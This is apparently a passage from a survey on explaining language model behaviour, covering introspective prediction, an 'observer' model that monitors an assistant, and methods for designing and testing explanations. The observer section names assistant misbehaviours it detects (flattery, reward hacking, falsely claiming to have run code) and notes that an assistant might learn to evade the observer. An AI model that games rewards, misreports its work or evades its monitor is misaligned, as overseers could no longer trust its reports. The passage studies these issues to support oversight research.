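The experiments in CHIVE can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own transcript, described an edit, and trained it to answer whether the edit would change its behaviour. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. On new investigations, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

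The training also carried over to a different test, in which the model had to predict whether removing a hint would change its answer. In one version, the hint was an opinion that the user included when asking for a moral judgement. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that its answer would change. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it did not. The larger model almost never predicted a change wrongly, but it recognised only 11% of the cases in which removing the user's opinion did change its answer.

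The models seem to have learned how they tend to behave rather than how to read their own internal state. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. Perhaps CHIVE's behaviours are so varied that both models were still learning the general patterns.

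Training the models to write full explanations, which named causes and the edits that would confirm them, worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but strong models predicted better from the transcript alone, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. A yes/no prediction explains much less, but it is easier to train and check.

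*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses similar training to detect misbehaviour. It adds an "observer" to Qwen3.6-27B, a third conversational role alongside the user and the assistant. The observer has the same weights as the assistant, but its only job is to answer questions about the assistant accurately. In the first stage of training, it predicts what the assistant will do and describes traits that the researchers have secretly given the assistant, such as talking like a pirate. In the second, it learns to reason about multiple-choice questions and prompts edited with CHIVE's method.

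The researchers tested it on five kinds of problem, including flattery, reward hacking and false claims to have run code:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant with general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Another model (GLM-5.3) reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |

The second stage of training, on edited prompts, probably contributed little to the top score, because the first stage alone reached 0.904 in a comparison of training data. When the observer reasoned before answering, the second stage raised the score from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3 achieves when it reasons from the transcript.

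The researchers also trained two larger models on the same data about Qwen, which scored only 0.684 and 0.647. They take this as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps, in contrast to the result from CHIVE. But both models also did worse than GLM-5.3, which wasn't trained on that data, so they may simply have learned poorly from it. The activation oracle did better than the observer, however, on questions about what the assistant would write next, answering 71% correctly compared with the observer's 63%.

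The assistant also unexpectedly became easier to monitor. Asking it directly about its behaviour gave an AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776, and every other method improved on average too. The researchers don't yet know why. They advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer. All these scores are for questions with a few fixed answers, and the researchers have not tested whether the observer's free-form explanations are accurate.

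## Methods for designing explanations

Most of the explanations described so far start from what a researcher can measure inside a model. A designer can instead start from a particular reader and decide what the reader has to do, which alternative output to compare with the actual one, how much detail to give, what to leave out, how to test the explanation and how to show its limits. Researchers have published methods for all of these decisions but have tested few of the methods on people.

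### Starting from the reader

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* introduced MIND-X, a design method with six steps:

1. Choose or build the AI system that needs explaining.
2. Find out how the readers themselves think about the task.
3. Have a language model explain the system's output in those terms.
4. Decide what the explanation should achieve, such as helping with a decision.
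5. Have a language model rewrite the explanation for that goal and those readers.
6. Test the result on people.

The researchers tried this on fake product reviews. They first interviewed ten people, who thought aloud while judging reviews. The interviewees tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. They distrusted contradictions, repeated recommendations and studio-quality photos. The researchers wrote these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT, which classified each review and explained its decision by citing the cues. In one explanation, ChatGPT noted that the reviewer had bought the product both as a Christmas gift for a daughter and as a birthday gift for a son.

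The 166 people who compared these explanations with highlighted words strongly preferred the sentences, but the study has several weaknesses. The ratings for satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, so the separate questions mostly measured one overall preference. The highlighted words came from a different classifier. ChatGPT classified every review correctly, so the study can't show whether its explanations would help readers notice a mistake. They might make mistakes harder to notice, since the final prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation".

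Readers' own ideas about a task can also be wrong. One interviewee believed that fake reviews were long and polished until they saw counterexamples. An explanation based on that belief would have sounded right to them and reinforced the error.

The researchers argue that faithfulness and intelligibility do not always go together. Highlighted words may accurately reflect a classifier but mean nothing to a shopper, while ChatGPT's sentences make sense but may not describe how it reached its answer. They conclude that faithfulness to the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a decision.

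Being faithful to a network's computation isn't enough to make an explanation useful, as the full trace of its arithmetic shows. Whether faithfulness is necessary depends on the reader's task. The contradiction about the gifts is a good reason for a shopper to distrust the review, even if ChatGPT ignored it. But an engineer who wants to know why ChatGPT flagged the review needs to know whether the contradiction affected its output. The researchers propose that explanations should fit both the model's procedure and the evidence in the world, with a test for each. Their study measured only opinions, however, and had no sentences known to be faithful, so it doesn't show that designers have to choose between the two qualities.

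### The contrast and the level of detail

For a shopper reading about a fake review, the obvious contrast is a genuine one, but a language model's output can be contrasted with tens of thousands of alternatives. Yin and Neubig chose the alternative, or foil, for their participants and got small gains in prediction. A designer could instead use the interviews in MIND-X's second step to ask people which output they had expected. For the Mary and John prompt, people who had expected "John" would need a different explanation from people who had expected "the".

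*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes three levels of detail: coarse, coarse-to-fine for domain experts, and fine-grained for developers, who may need individual weights and activations. In its medical example, the coarse explanation for a model's pneumonia prediction cites fever, cough and an abnormal chest X-ray. The finer one adds that the model's attention map centres on a 2 cm opacity in the right lower lung. A doctor could check that spot on the X-ray, but attention weights don't establish what caused the prediction, so the finer explanation is more specific without being better evidence about the model.

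Sometimes readers need a broader pattern rather than finer detail. A classifier may treat the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review is fake, which makes little sense by itself. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) used a language model to conjecture which broader writing patterns such words reflect. Readers who saw only the words often ignored them or made up reasons unrelated to the classifier. When shown the conjectures, eight participants began to reason about patterns of language. However, participants tended to accept conjectures that matched their own rules of thumb, so their agreement is weak evidence that the conjectures were true.

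### Explanations as stories

A list of influential facts leaves the reader to work out how they fit together. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, therefore argue that explanations should be stories. They draw four criteria from linguistics and the social sciences:

- a continuous structure with a beginning, middle and end
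- explicit causes and effects
- fluent sentences without list-like repetition
- a varied vocabulary with plenty of active verbs

They also propose seven automatic measures. These use perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The first measures how much the order of the sentences matters:

continuous structure = (perplexity with sentences shuffled − original perplexity) / original perplexity

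Shuffling a sample story about a loan applicant raised its perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, for a score of 0.52. A list of the same facts went from 4.65 to 6.49 and scored 0.40. Another measure rewards varied but predictable wording:

fluency and diversity = (share of word pairs that are distinct)² / ln(perplexity)

Here the story scored 0.31 and the list 0.25. The other five measures start with how quickly a text becomes predictable as sentences are added, then each adjusts for one property of the wording, such as the share of verbs or of causal phrases like "due to".

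Across six datasets, the measures separated template-based lists from GPT-4.1's stories more consistently than ordinary text statistics did. Adding the four criteria to a prompt that already asked for a story made no significant difference.

But a good story can be false, and none of the seven measures tests whether it is true. Cedro and Martens wrote a deliberately meaningless text, which includes the line "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction", to show that such text can easily score well on ordinary statistics. Its fluency and diversity score, calculated from their figures, is 0.31, the same as the real story's. It would probably also score well on causal phrases, since it contains "therefore", "as a result" and "consequently".

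Some of their sample explanations are also wrong. GPT-4.1 based them on SHAP values, a common estimate of how much each fact contributed to a prediction. For one loan applicant, the SHAP values for age and renting a home had the same sign, so both facts pushed the prediction in the same direction. But in a story written to meet the four criteria, age lowers the risk and renting raises it. The story also explains why the model leaned towards high risk, although the model had predicted that the applicant was a good credit risk.

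Asking for causes may encourage such errors, because SHAP values give the size and direction of a contribution but no reason for it. The writer has to supply the reason, such as the suggestion in another story about the same applicant that "responsible young renters can still be reliable borrowers". A designer can at least catch errors of direction with a method by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, cited by Cedro and Martens, that compares the rank, sign and value of each fact in a story with the original numbers.

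### Details on demand

Leaving out detail makes an explanation faster to read, but readers may want that detail. In *Less or More* (2025), 44 people received recommendations from a language model on very small screens. They accepted more of the recommendations when the explanation was a few structured pieces of text that they could take in at a glance. However, they were less satisfied with these explanations than with ordinary sentences, and wanted the missing detail. Accepting more recommendations isn't necessarily good, since it would also include accepting bad ones.

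A layered explanation gives a short answer first and lets the reader open the details. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) describes a plan for one that shows a plain summary, then the passages that influenced the classification, then a ranked list of features. The researchers have not yet evaluated it.

There is better evidence for interactive displays. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 students check worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted mistake, in one of four formats:

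| Format | Judged correctly as right or wrong | Faulty step found | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in colour-coded steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of linked quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy, while the differences in time could be due to chance. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% on the first measure, higher than any group. The results for finding the faulty step are more convincing, since students could not find it by always giving the same answer.

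The interactive formats also added a summary of the problem, a side-by-side layout and playback buttons, so it is unclear which change helped. The students were checking written arithmetic, where a careful reader can see the mistake, but readers can't check patching results just by reading them. No study seems to have tested layered explanations that lead down to that kind of causal detail.

### The dead salmon test

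In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some gave positive results by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar test for explanations of neural networks. The researcher applies the same method to copies of the network with random weights, which can't have learned the task. If the explanations of the random copies score as well as the explanation of the real network, the score is no evidence that the method found something the network had learned. With B random copies, the p-value is

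p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

For example, if 3 of 100 copies do at least as well as the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough for p to fall below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the real network.

The paper tests linear probes this way. In BERT, an older language model, probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. For identifying parts of speech, only probes at the middle layers passed this comparison. The words themselves carry much of this information, and some of it survives a pass through random layers.

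In another experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model, Pythia-160M. This time the random copies kept the model's trained token embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes after the random layers explained 38%. Probes on the real model's final layers did significantly better, so the model adds something to what the embeddings contain. Keeping the embeddings therefore tests a narrower question than randomising everything, and researchers should report which they did.

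The test would also suit written explanations of circuits. Recovery scores are ratios, so they could be high even in a random network. If the clean and corrupted logit differences were only 0.02 apart, a head that restored 0.01 would score 50%. A language model asked to summarise such scores might well write a fluent account of heads that copy names, especially if its training data described the real circuit. A designer should therefore run the whole procedure, including the writing, on the random network. The paper acknowledges that the test is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can pass it and still get the mechanism wrong.

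### Training the model to be checkable

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) proposes training the model so that some claims about its activations are easy to check, rather than testing explanations of a finished model. Dingeto proposes this after finding problems with NLAs. When individual claims in a released NLA's explanations were changed to false ones, the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims, though the test probably misses some. In small artificial settings where every fact was known, NLAs also developed private codes, meaning false wording that their own reconstructors relied on. Denamganaï had proved only that such codes were possible.

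Flow-NLA tries to improve explanations by changing the NLA's reward. Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the model that the NLA explains. During training, simple linear predictors read the model's activations at one layer and have to identify chosen facts about the text, such as whether certain words occurred recently. The model and the predictors together minimise

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

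The weight w sets how much the prediction loss counts in training. Because this loss also changes the model's parameters, the model learns to store the chosen facts in a form that a linear formula can extract. Dingeto then measures success with new probes, in case only the predictors trained with the model can extract the facts.

These are the main results for Pythia-160M. The first, third and fourth rows are AUROC scores, where guessing gives 0.5:

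| Test | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| New probes detect the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Words stated by a new NLA that were really in the text | 6% | 44% |
| A probe tells the NLA's true claims from its false ones | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| The same, after an adversary inserts false claims chosen to keep the reconstruction score high | 0.51 | 0.95 |

Even with RECAP, most of the words stated in the NLA's output were not in the text, so the probe is a much better guide to the text than the NLA's sentence. A designer could combine them by generating explanations with the NLA and showing readers only the claims that the probe confirms.

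The language-modelling loss rises more when the model has to keep more facts readable. For 64 words, it rose by 0.010 nats, which makes the correct next token about 1% less probable on average. That rise could be due to chance. For 512 words, it rose by 0.14–0.20 nats, which makes the correct token 13–18% less probable. An early attempt with 512 words failed entirely because each word was usually absent, so the predictors did well by always predicting "absent", and the model didn't have to store anything. Giving the rarer cases more weight fixed this.

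RECAP's predictors also have to be kept during any further training, because without them the facts become hard to read again within a few hundred steps. The method gives no advantage for words outside the chosen list, and adding it to a model requires retraining. Its most important limitation for explaining outputs is that it shows what an activation stores, not what the model uses. When Dingeto patched the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed. A probe might confirm that an activation records John's name as repeated, but showing that this is why the model chose "Mary" would still require an intervention.

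### Stating the limits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers who present an explanation state which behaviour and inputs it covers, how much error remains, how much the result varies between runs, which random networks they compared it with, and which rival explanations still fit.

The paper illustrates rival explanations with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A alone, B alone, and the two together each give the right output for both inputs. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't leave a single explanation, because A alone and B alone are the same size. But if we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both.

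Until someone runs those tests, the evidence supports the claim that either A or B is enough, but not the claim that A produced the output. The same caution applies to GPT-2 Small, where backup heads can copy "Mary" if the usual heads are missing. In a large network, it may be hard to know which interventions would distinguish between the rival explanations.

There is little evidence on whether readers benefit from such statements. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, the warning about unusual layouts may have helped, but it was about the specific feature that caused the formula's mistake. A general notice that the explanation may be incomplete would probably help less.

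### A layered explanation of "Mary"

The example below applies these decisions to the Mary and John prompt. Its reader is an engineer who expected "John" and may want to change the model. The figures are averages over many similar prompts, taken from Mahale's patching and Wang and colleagues' experiments, but a working tool would calculate them for the specific prompt. Mahale listed L10H0 as a backup head, but the example treats it as a name mover because it is one of the three in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

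| Layer | What the engineer reads |
|---|---|
| Answer | The model chose "Mary" rather than "John" mainly because the prompt names John twice and Mary once. |
| Heads | L7H3 and L8H10 turn attention away from John. L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0 then copy "Mary" to the output, and L10H6 can do the same as a backup. |
| Share covered | Patched one at a time, these six heads have recovery scores that add up to 61.4%. |
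| Removal | Without all six, Mary's lead over John falls only from 3.36 to about 2.6, so other parts of the model can do most of the work. |
| Prediction | If the prompt also says "Mary had a good day", Mary's lead should shrink. |
| Limits | This does not explain why "Mary" beat "the", and it gives no warning that the model usually fails when the object is "the keys". |

The prediction follows from the top sentence, because the extra remark removes the difference described there. It is also correct, as Wang and colleagues found when they added such remarks. But their result was known before the illustration was written, so a fair test would need an altered prompt that nobody has tried.

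The 61.4% probably includes some influence twice, because L7H3 and L8H10 work largely by changing what the later heads do. Testing the six heads together would give a better figure.

An engineer who read only the first two layers of the explanation might delete the six heads and expect the model to stop answering "Mary". The removal layer shows that the model would still give that answer. Someone who only wanted to predict the model's answer to an ordinary prompt could stop reading after the first sentence.
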